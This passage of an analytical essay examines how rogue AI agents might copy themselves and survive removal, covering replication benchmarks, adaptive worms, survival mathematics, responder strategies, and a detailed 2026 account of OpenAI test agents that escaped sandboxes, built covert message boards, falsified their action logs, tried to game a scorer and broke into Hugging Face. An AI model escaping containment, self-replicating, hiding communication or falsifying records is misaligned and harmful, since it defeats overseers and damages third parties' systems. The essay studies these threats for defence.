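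Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's use of one, citing its small sample, its framing, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, estimated that AI had really made work about 1.55 times as fast, not four times. It also calculated that a fourfold increase would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The forecasters now believe that AI has sped up progress by nearly that much. Either AI's contribution grew enormously between April and October, or at least one of these estimates is wrong.

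### Can AI practise research judgement?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Research in this sense is open-ended, since it can take months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. That is the best reason to doubt that AI will take over all of this work soon.

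METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. That would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Newer models may do better, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't be enough to show that.

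*AI 2027* accounts for this objection. Agent-3's superhuman coding only quadruples the pace of progress on algorithms, partly because "research taste", the ability to choose promising work, is hard to train. To train it, OpenBrain gives each group of a thousand copies a few hundred processors and a research problem, then scores the group on how impressive its results are. Many small experiments could provide practice that a few large ones can't, if the judgement learned from them carries over. But the same scoring also teaches the copies to impress their judges, which is how the story's AI systems become dishonest.

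Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line and project a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. If judgement is harder to practise than the trend suggests, those dates are too early. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar disagreement, in which Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 produces AI more competent than any human expert at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

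A delay would also help people keep control. In June 2027, OpenBrain's research would still slow by half without its human researchers. As long as a company needs people to choose experiments and interpret results, some of them will understand the work well enough to notice sabotage.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems might not need superhuman judgement if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could immediately run an enormous number of copies.

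The estimate assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years, or enough to run 317 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took 100 days, the same computers could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, though in 100 days they would use as much computation as the training did.

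Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, and his result is only as reliable as the ratio between them. The report's central estimate of the computation needed to run a copy is ten times higher than his, which would reduce the number of copies to 32 million if the training computation stayed the same. *AI 2027* forecasts that OpenBrain's new data centres will be able to handle a training run of 10²⁸ calculations, which by Karnofsky's estimate would be enough to run 3.2 million copies for a year. But the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computation, so the initial number might not matter for long.

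Karnofsky's argument depends more on his other assumptions. He assumes that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He also assumes that they can do everything a remote worker can, which means they improvise as well as people do. His argument is therefore a good reason to think a takeover doesn't require superintelligence, but it doesn't show that AI systems with weak fluid intelligence could carry one out.

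Running many copies can make up for some of that weakness. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their failures are not independent. If there is a 20% chance that the problem lies in a shared blind spot, even a billion copies can't raise the chance of success above 80%. KataGo's trouble with rings was a blind spot of this kind.

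A large population of copies would also struggle to keep the plan secret. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of making a mistake that reveals the plan, 317 million copies will make about 317 such mistakes every day. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents, but thinks that people would keep using AI anyway and that most of the systems would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, like a population before a revolution. This again depends on people continuing to trust AI. Using several different models would reduce the shared blind spots, but the models would then have to bargain with one another.

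Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and run very few human-level systems. A single AI could then make a few copies of itself on servers it had broken into, recruit human helpers, and earn money to rent more computers. It would have no trusted position to protect it, so its first copies would have to survive any attempt to remove them.

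## Conficker and self-copying AI agents: surviving attempts at removal

A program does not need intelligence to survive a determined effort to remove it. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help. It appeared in November 2008, and six years later it was still running on nearly a million computers, although its makers had long since abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traced its rise and decline in 62 countries, using records from servers that defenders had set up to receive the worm's requests for instructions.

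Like the Conficker worm, an AI agent that had escaped onto other people's computers would have to copy itself faster than responders removed the copies. Conficker's history helps show which parts of this task require thought.

### How Conficker outlived its makers

Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already patched, but in January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch. On December 29, 2008, its makers released a second version that could also spread through USB devices and shared folders with weak passwords.

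Each day, the infected machines checked 250 new internet addresses for instructions. The makers could reach the machines by registering just one of these addresses, but anyone trying to cut off the makers had to block all 250. In late January, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March, and the makers used these errors to send a third version of Conficker to part of the network. This version checked 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

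Conficker's human makers did all of this adapting. They wrote each new version in response to a particular obstacle, and they had weeks to do it. In April 2009, they used the worm to sell a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people bought. The police then stepped up their search, and in 2011 they arrested several people connected with the fraud.

By that time the makers had lost control of most of the network and nobody was improving the worm, but it kept spreading until about the end of 2010, when it seems to have run out of unprotected machines. After that, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The decline was 37% a year in the median country and ranged from about 23% to more than 50% across countries. At 37% a year, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

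Neglect explains why the decline was so slow. Many owners didn't know that their computers were infected, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers saw little reason to clean up a worm that nobody controlled any more. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help people remove malware, but they had no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. Infected machines disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

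Other criminal networks survived because their operators rebuilt them. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind a malicious program called Emotet and made arrests. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on AI agents that copy themselves, Emotet was spreading again within a year. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* reports that researchers took over a network called Waledac in September 2010 and that its successor, Kelihos, appeared three months later. Defenders then took over Kelihos several times, and its operators rebuilt it each time.

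These cases suggest two ways a program can survive without being clever. Conficker lasted because nobody bothered to remove the last copies, and Emotet came back because skilled people rebuilt it. A rogue AI agent could benefit from neglect as Conficker did, but if it had no human helpers, it would have to do the rebuilding itself.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. For example, a model may have to pass an identity check at a simulated financial service or buy time on a cloud computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less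 than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the computers they ran on. AISI notes that the tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would require completing many of them in sequence undetected. It had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

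Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In each run, an agent received a single instruction to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there, together with its harness. The target computers ran web applications that the researchers had written, each with one common kind of weakness planted in it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

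| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The Qwen models copied themselves.

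For several models, breaking into the target was easier than installing a working copy there. Opus 4.5 got full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Installing a large model on an unfamiliar computer brings many small surprises, such as missing software or too little disk space, and Opus 4.6 handled these much better than Opus 4.5. In some runs it downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. These steps required only a modest ability to handle novelty, and the agent could see immediately whether each one had worked.

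Copies could also make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

Nobody was defending the targets, and the agents didn't have to find them. The applications also contained login details that real ones would rarely expose. In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environment to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly also thinks that anyone sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would soon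 attract attention. Air and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by pointing out that large transfers are routine in data centres that run AI. Both points can be right, since an agent would stand out on an ordinary office network, but most office computers couldn't run such a large model anyway.

### A worm that adapts, and models on television boxes

Conficker's makers had to write a new version whenever they wanted the worm to spread in a new way. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that generates a separate plan for each machine it encounters (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). It runs an open-weight LLM on the computers it has already taken over, so no AI company can cut it off by closing an account.

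*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results of running the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained control of about 23 machines and installed copies on about 20. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the LLM's training had ended. People had already found these weaknesses and described them in published security notices. The worm had to turn the descriptions into working attacks, roughly as Conficker's makers did with a flaw that Microsoft had announced.

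The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm. Ordinary measures would still stop it from spreading, such as installing patches, changing stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into separate parts. The experiment is good evidence that software can now do some of the adapting that once required a programmer, but it gives little indication of how the worm would fare against a programmer who was also adapting the network's defences.

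Self-copying AI agents may not need powerful computers for long. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap internet-connected hardware, including the kinds of chip found in television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got a copy of an AI model to run on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

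They estimate that such a population would double every few days. If it doubled every five days and didn't run out of devices, a single copy would become a million in 100 days. Neglect kept Conficker alive, and people neglect cheap devices too. They are even less likely to notice a worm on their oven than on their computer, and many of these devices never receive repairs.

### Agents that consist of a few pages of text

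An agent may be able to spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built on OpenClaw, the freely available harness that the *Agents of Chaos* experiment used. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that describe its character, aims and habits. For its thinking, the agent relies on an LLM that it contacts over the internet. To copy itself, it only has to put its text files on another server and start the harness there. Even with its accumulated notes, it would probably need less than a millionth of the storage that a large model's weights take up.

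In the essay's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent uses her account to set up the server while she sleeps, and in the morning there are two agents with the same character. Current models can do this easily. The situation becomes worrying if Alice forgets about the copy, or if the copy earns enough to pay its own bills and rents a server of its own.

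Keeping the copy running is harder because it relies on other people's services. The essay lists four ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can close an agent's server, LLM providers can refuse to answer its requests, financial companies can block its money, and security researchers can look for flaws in its harness. An agent may be able to get around each of these by switching to another company or to an open-weight model. But it has to switch before it loses access to its current LLM, because without an LLM it is a text file that can't take any action.

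This dependence makes such agents less dangerous than an escaped model. The essay compares them to computer viruses, which do society a lot of harm without threatening civilisation. It also predicts that they will appear sooner, because copying themselves takes so little skill.

### Selection among copies

A population of copies can adapt even if no single copy is good at adapting. OpenClaw agents edit their own files as they work, so copies gradually diverge. Some differences help a copy survive, and that copy's descendants inherit them. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that after enough generations, the surviving agents will be better at spreading and more inclined to spread.

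For example, suppose there are 10,000 copies, nearly all of which pay for their servers through the same company, and responders persuade that company to close the accounts. If one copy in 1,000 happened to pay in some other way, about ten copies survive. If those ten double every week, there are more than 10,000 again after ten weeks, all using a payment method that the responders haven't blocked. The population recovers without any copy working out how to get around the ban.

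Selection can replace improvisation here because there are many copies and losing one matters little. Unlike improvisation, though, selection requires that some copy already have the right difference when responders act, and that the survivors have time to multiply. If responders took a second measure after one week, when there were only 20 copies, and each copy again had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, the chance that any copy survived would be about 2%.

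Taking several measures at once would be better still. If three unrelated measures each miss one copy in 1,000, a copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving all three, and the chance that any copy in a population of 10,000 survives is about one in 100,000. If responders take the same measures several months apart, the population can recover after each one. Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once for this reason.

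Selection also doesn't necessarily produce dangerous agents. When responders remove the copies they notice, the survivors may be the ones that do the least harm. A copy that runs scams will earn more money than one that writes cheap ads, but it will also give people a reason to hunt for it.

The essay presents an argument without reporting an experiment. The hostile instructions that researchers have so far passed from agent to agent are less adaptable than the argument requires. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that existing versions work on only one kind of agent software and can't adapt to others by themselves.

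### When a line of copies dies out

Mathematicians use a simple model of births and deaths to calculate whether a population will survive. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate b, and responders remove each copy at an average rate d. Let q be the probability that a lineage, meaning one copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out.

Consider what happens first to the original copy. With probability d/(b + d), responders remove it before it has copied itself, and the lineage ends. With probability b/(b + d), it makes a copy first. There are now two copies, each with its own possible descendants, and the lineage ends only if both lines die out, which has probability q × q. Therefore

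q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

Multiplying by b + d and rearranging gives (q − 1)(bq − d) = 0, so q is either 1 or d/b. The lineage is certain to die out if b is no greater than d, and otherwise dies out with probability d/b.

Suppose that each copy makes 1.1 new copies a week on average and that responders remove copies at a rate of 1.0 a week. The lineage has an advantage, but it still dies out with probability 1.0/1.1, or 91%, because a single copy can easily be unlucky before it has any descendants. If several lineages start independently, all of them have to be unlucky:

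| Independent lineages at the start | Probability that all die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.007% |

Responders therefore gain a great deal by acting early. When there is one copy, they will probably eliminate it even if it spreads slightly faster than they can remove it. Once there are a hundred, responders can no longer count on luck and have to slow the copying or speed up removal, but a small change is enough. If they raise the removal rate from 1.0 to 1.2, the hundred lineages are certain to die out, and there is an even chance that all of them will be gone within about six months.

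Air and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the rates of copying and removal. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. Suppose a copy lasts 10 days, attempts one break-in an hour and succeeds 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did. It will make about 80 copies in its lifetime, and its lineage will almost certainly survive. But this assumes an endless supply of easy targets. If the copy finds a suitable target only once a month, it will make an average of 0.11 copies, and its lineage will die out. To replace itself on average, a copy would need a target about every three days, or every seven hours if its success rate against real companies were 3%. Air and colleagues think finding suitable computers would probably be the main obstacle, but they didn't test this.

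### A weakness that all the copies share

The figure of 0.007% depends on the lineages being independent, but copies of one agent share its blind spots and may rent computers from the same few companies. Suppose responders have a 5% chance of finding a weakness they can use against all the copies at once. The probability that a hundred lineages die out is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00007, or just over 5%. That is about 700 times as high as before, and it would still be 5% with a million copies.

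Such a weakness can be hard to repair, as it was for KataGo, but running the copies on different models could protect the population. Suppose half the copies ran on one model and half on another, and responders had an independent 5% chance of finding a fatal weakness in each model. They would then have a 0.25% chance of finding one in both. But a person or an AI would have to get agents working on the second model, which takes more skill than making another copy of the first agent.

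An agent made of text and an agent that carries its own model differ most in how well they could survive attempts at removal. If every copy of the text agent relies on one company's LLM, that company can stop them all once it learns to recognise their requests. No company can do this to an agent that carries its own model, and responders who found a flaw in that agent might reach only some of its hidden copies.

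b and d are also constant in the model, but in practice they wouldn't stay constant for long. Conficker's spread slowed when it ran out of unprotected machines. Removal speeds up when people start to worry, as they did in January 2009, and slows down when they lose interest.

### What responders could do

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response to a hostile AI into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from spreading by cutting off what it needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the AI, and it has to be complete before responders switch everything back on, because a single dormant copy could start the spread again. Conficker's responders achieved a kind of containment when they cut the worm's makers off from it, but they never finished removing the worm.

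The framework grades containment measures by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating a few machines, affect no more than one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down parts of the internet and denying the AI computing power across several countries. In Class 2, governments switch off power grids and accept that billions of people may lose medical care, food or water.

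How drastic the response would have to be depends on the kind of AI involved. In the framework, a "nuisance rogue" is an AI that resists being shut down but lacks the ability or access to cause serious trouble. An "ARA swarm" (from autonomous replication and adaptation) is a large population of modestly capable agents spread across cloud servers and consumer devices, where responders can't easily find them all. According to the framework, Class 1 measures might fail against an AI on consumer devices, because authorities have less control over those devices than over data centres. Even if its agents were no cleverer than a nuisance rogue, the swarm would be harder to remove because of where it was running.

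The framework describes proposals from a 2025 analysis by Vermeer, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer considers a worldwide internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, and purpose-built AI systems. These include a "hunter/killer" that would find and delete rogue agents, and "digital vermin" that would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources rogue agents need. In the growth model, the hunter raises d and the vermin lower b. Both are hypothetical. Vermeer doubts that the vermin could compete with a rogue AI, and a hunter might need almost as much freedom as the agents it was hunting, which would make it a second system to worry about. A complete internet shutdown would also be very difficult.

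Many of the more ordinary measures, such as seizing a server or adding an identity check, wouldn't force an agent to improvise. If a company repairs a flaw, for example, an agent can move to computers whose owners haven't installed the repair. These measures still help because they change b or d, and enough of them could make a population shrink.

An agent needs real improvisation once it has no easy responses left. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, also at RAND, propose securing computer systems so thoroughly that even a superintelligent agent would have to use methods with a substantial risk of failure or discovery. One such method is persuading people, which is risky because they may hide their suspicions.

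Responders could make it harder for the agents to survive by acting unpredictably. They could set up decoy computers that look neglected, change their methods before the agents have recovered, and take several unannounced measures on the same day. The surviving copies would then have to work out why the others had vanished, which an agent relying only on a lucky inherited habit couldn't do. A copy that fell into a trap couldn't report what happened, so the survivors would have few clues, and a wrong guess could lead them into the next trap.

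Responders in such a campaign have to agree on a plan and keep to it. The Conficker Working Group had to block hundreds and later tens of thousands of addresses every day, and mistakes on only two occasions let Conficker's makers back in. A group hunting AI agents would have to coordinate hosting companies, LLM providers and banks in many countries, some of which might not care.

### Persisting and growing

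The grades for novelty demand differ sharply between an agent that only has to exist somewhere and one that is trying to become powerful.

| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Finding money and computers | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Outlasting routine clean-up | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
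| Outlasting a coordinated hunt | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Growing into a serious threat | High | High | Medium | High | High |

A system that is poor at improvising could reach the first three stages. It has to copy itself somewhat faster than people remove it, and if it does little damage, people may make little effort to remove it. Conficker kept a million machines infected this way. AI agents that persisted like this could meet the broad definition of loss of control, though Stix and colleagues would probably class most such cases as deviations.

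AI agents that survive because nobody bothers to remove them lose that protection as they spread. An agent that needs more computing power has to take it from someone, and the most useful computers belong to organisations that watch them closely. Stealing or earning large sums leaves records with banks. Conficker's defenders organised when they saw how large it had become, before it had done much harm, and the police became more determined after its makers used it for fraud. A population that grew from a thousand agents to a million would probably face similar pressure, and the methods it had relied on when small would no longer be enough.

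A large population of agents also isn't necessarily powerful. A small model running on a million television boxes would still make mistakes when it combined several steps. The copies could send spam, guess passwords or overload websites, as criminal networks already do. To take over an institution or defeat a government, they would also have to coordinate in secret, which gets harder as their number grows.

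Human help could close part of this gap. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use self-copying agents than about agents acting alone. A criminal gang could update its agents after every setback, as Emotet's operators did, and would have a reason to make them profitable.

Even without a gang, a marginal population might not stay marginal. Developers keep releasing better open-weight models, and an agent that can install one model can probably install its successor. Text-based agents improve without installing anything whenever their LLM provider upgrades its service. Conficker stopped improving when its makers left, but AI agents that survived for two years could gain abilities that nobody had when they started. A group of agents that responders had dismissed as a nuisance might then become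 good enough at improvising to survive a serious attempt to remove it.

As of October 2026, nobody had reported such a population of self-copying AI agents. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. But in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, AI agents had already broken out of the environment meant to hold them and into other people's systems.

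## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: AI agents meeting real obstacles

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in breaking into its servers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI thought it had cut them off from the internet. Researchers had previously tested self-copying agents on deliberately vulnerable targets, but the agents in this break-in faced the working defences of two companies.

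Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, where two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a technical report.

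### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software from a store on OpenAI's network. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full abilities.

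About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents had large enough budgets to work for days.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks the known flaw can't lead to the flag, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700, since (0.93/198)/(0.07/700) = 47.

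Within hours, the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But their instructions ruled out every method except the intended one, and they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer checks how an agent obtained its flag. They spent the following days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

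### From a request for help to a break-in

The agents' cooperation began in training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May some had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't understand what it meant.

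On June 27, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI then repaired the flaw the agents had been exploiting, rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on July 7.

By the next day, the agents had recreated the message board "through a completely different mechanism", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had discovered that it could create folders in the store. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents could read the folders' names and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53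 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On the morning of July 9, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to other agents. Hundreds eventually worked on its projects. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling one another's work, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

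The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for records of earlier attempts at the test or clues about the scorer. On July 10, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet. Early on Saturday, July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal private files, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the group had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems. It also downloaded four private code repositories, but it found little that helped with the test.

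The agents often recognised that they had left their assigned task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

### How the agents dealt with each obstacle

The third column below sorts the agents' responses into practised competence, trial and error, and new approaches.

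| Obstacle | What the agents did | Kind of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Found flaws in the software store and sent requests through it | Practised competence | Success |
| No permitted way to contact other agents | Wrote messages in folder names | New approach, based on an earlier habit | Success |
| No access to private datasets | Looked for exposed login credentials | Practised competence | Success |
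| Hugging Face blocked traffic from OpenAI's servers | Tried other routes, including another company's sandbox | Trial and error | Success |
| Protected Hugging Face servers | Found unknown flaws and combined them | Practised competence | Success |
| Crowded board, mistaken identities | Introduced mailboxes and cryptographic signatures | Practised competence in a new setting | Partial success |
| The scorer ran only after an agent had finished | Left scripts behind to report on it | New approach | Partial success |
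| The record of their own actions | Falsified new entries and tried to erase old ones | New approach, refined by trial and error | Partial success |
| Unexplained sandbox resets | Looked for patterns and tried to cause resets | Trial and error | Failure |
| Hugging Face cut off access | Waited, or told the others | No effective response | Failure |

These classifications are debatable. Nobody had described some of the flaws before, so those flaws were new to the agents. But the agents had practised looking for flaws in software, and they could see at once whether an attack had worked. In this respect, breaking into Hugging Face was like solving an open mathematical problem, where the answer is unknown but the kind of work is familiar.

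The message board was less inventive than it looks, given the model's training. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to leave notes for one another when they had no permitted way to communicate, and that training had reinforced this. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. Its agents still had to find a new place for their messages in July, but they didn't have to come up with the idea of a message board. OpenAI had never meant to teach them this, so developers can't rely on the list of tasks a system was supposed to learn to know what it has practised.

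A better example of handling novelty is how the agents studied the scorer. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never watch the scorer at work. On July 9, one agent realised that a script could keep running after the agent stopped and send a message to the board when something read the flag. The first scripts raised false alarms because the agents that wrote them triggered them by accident. A few then detected the real scorer but revealed little about it. Two days later, after many failures, a script sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

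The agents made this discovery as a group, and some of them lost their chance of passing as a result. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to try risky experiments. On July 9, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because they had crashed themselves while testing a way to falsify their records. Much of what looks like ingenuity was trial and error by a group that could continue after losing members, and a single agent that had to survive could not have learned this way.

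The agents did much worse when the feedback was unclear. Their sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and they wanted to predict or cause these resets. They blamed a shortage of memory until other agents reported resets that happened without a shortage. One agent inferred a schedule from very little evidence and told its team to prepare for a reset that didn't come, and another volunteered to trigger a reset and never returned.

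The agents were also wrong about the scorer, the overseer they most needed to understand. Their belief was reasonable given their instructions and the published paper, and they couldn't have tested it without ending a run. But the mistake led hundreds of agents to work on a problem they didn't have. A system trying to deceive human overseers would often be in the same position, relying on documents and guesses about people whose reactions it couldn't safely test.

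### What happened when responders acted

For most of the intrusion, the agents faced fixed defences, such as network restrictions, bot filters and scanners that look for exposed passwords, with no person working against them. The main break-in took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI has monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

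The attack was fading before Hugging Face intervened. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended their runs.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and had them removed from the other company's sandbox. It later estimated that they had been inside its systems for about two and a half days, and it recovered records of roughly 17,600 of their actions. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight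 model running on the company's own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

METR's report includes three agents' reactions to the lockout. One saw an error message, guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that its login had expired, considered making a new one, and also decided to wait. A third told the board that the login no longer worked. None mentioned that somebody might have discovered them. These reactions are the most direct evidence of how the agents dealt with a responder, and they did so badly. But the evidence is only three short excerpts from a group that had lost its coordinators, and more capable agents with a stronger reason to stay might have done better.

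Agents got around OpenAI's early July repairs within two days, but they didn't have to guess what the responders would do next. The responders had rebuilt the store and moved on, without realising how important the message board was. A new batch of agents then explored the rebuilt store and found another opening. The episode shows that a single repair achieves little if nobody checks whether it has worked.

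The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. From July 13, they moved further into its internal network, and on July 19 they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They may have turned to OpenAI because Hugging Face had shut them out, or because the earlier attack had produced so little. An alarm that day finally led to a full investigation. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company on July 20 and worked out that both companies were investigating the same incident.

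This time the responders kept going. They stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the store that had carried messages, and restricted network access. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, though it found and stopped one little-used version on July 29. The company could stop the agents without outwitting them because they had depended on its computers throughout.

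### Similar behaviour at other companies

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude has worked around restrictions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but according to Fortune, nobody detected and reported the incident for two months. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

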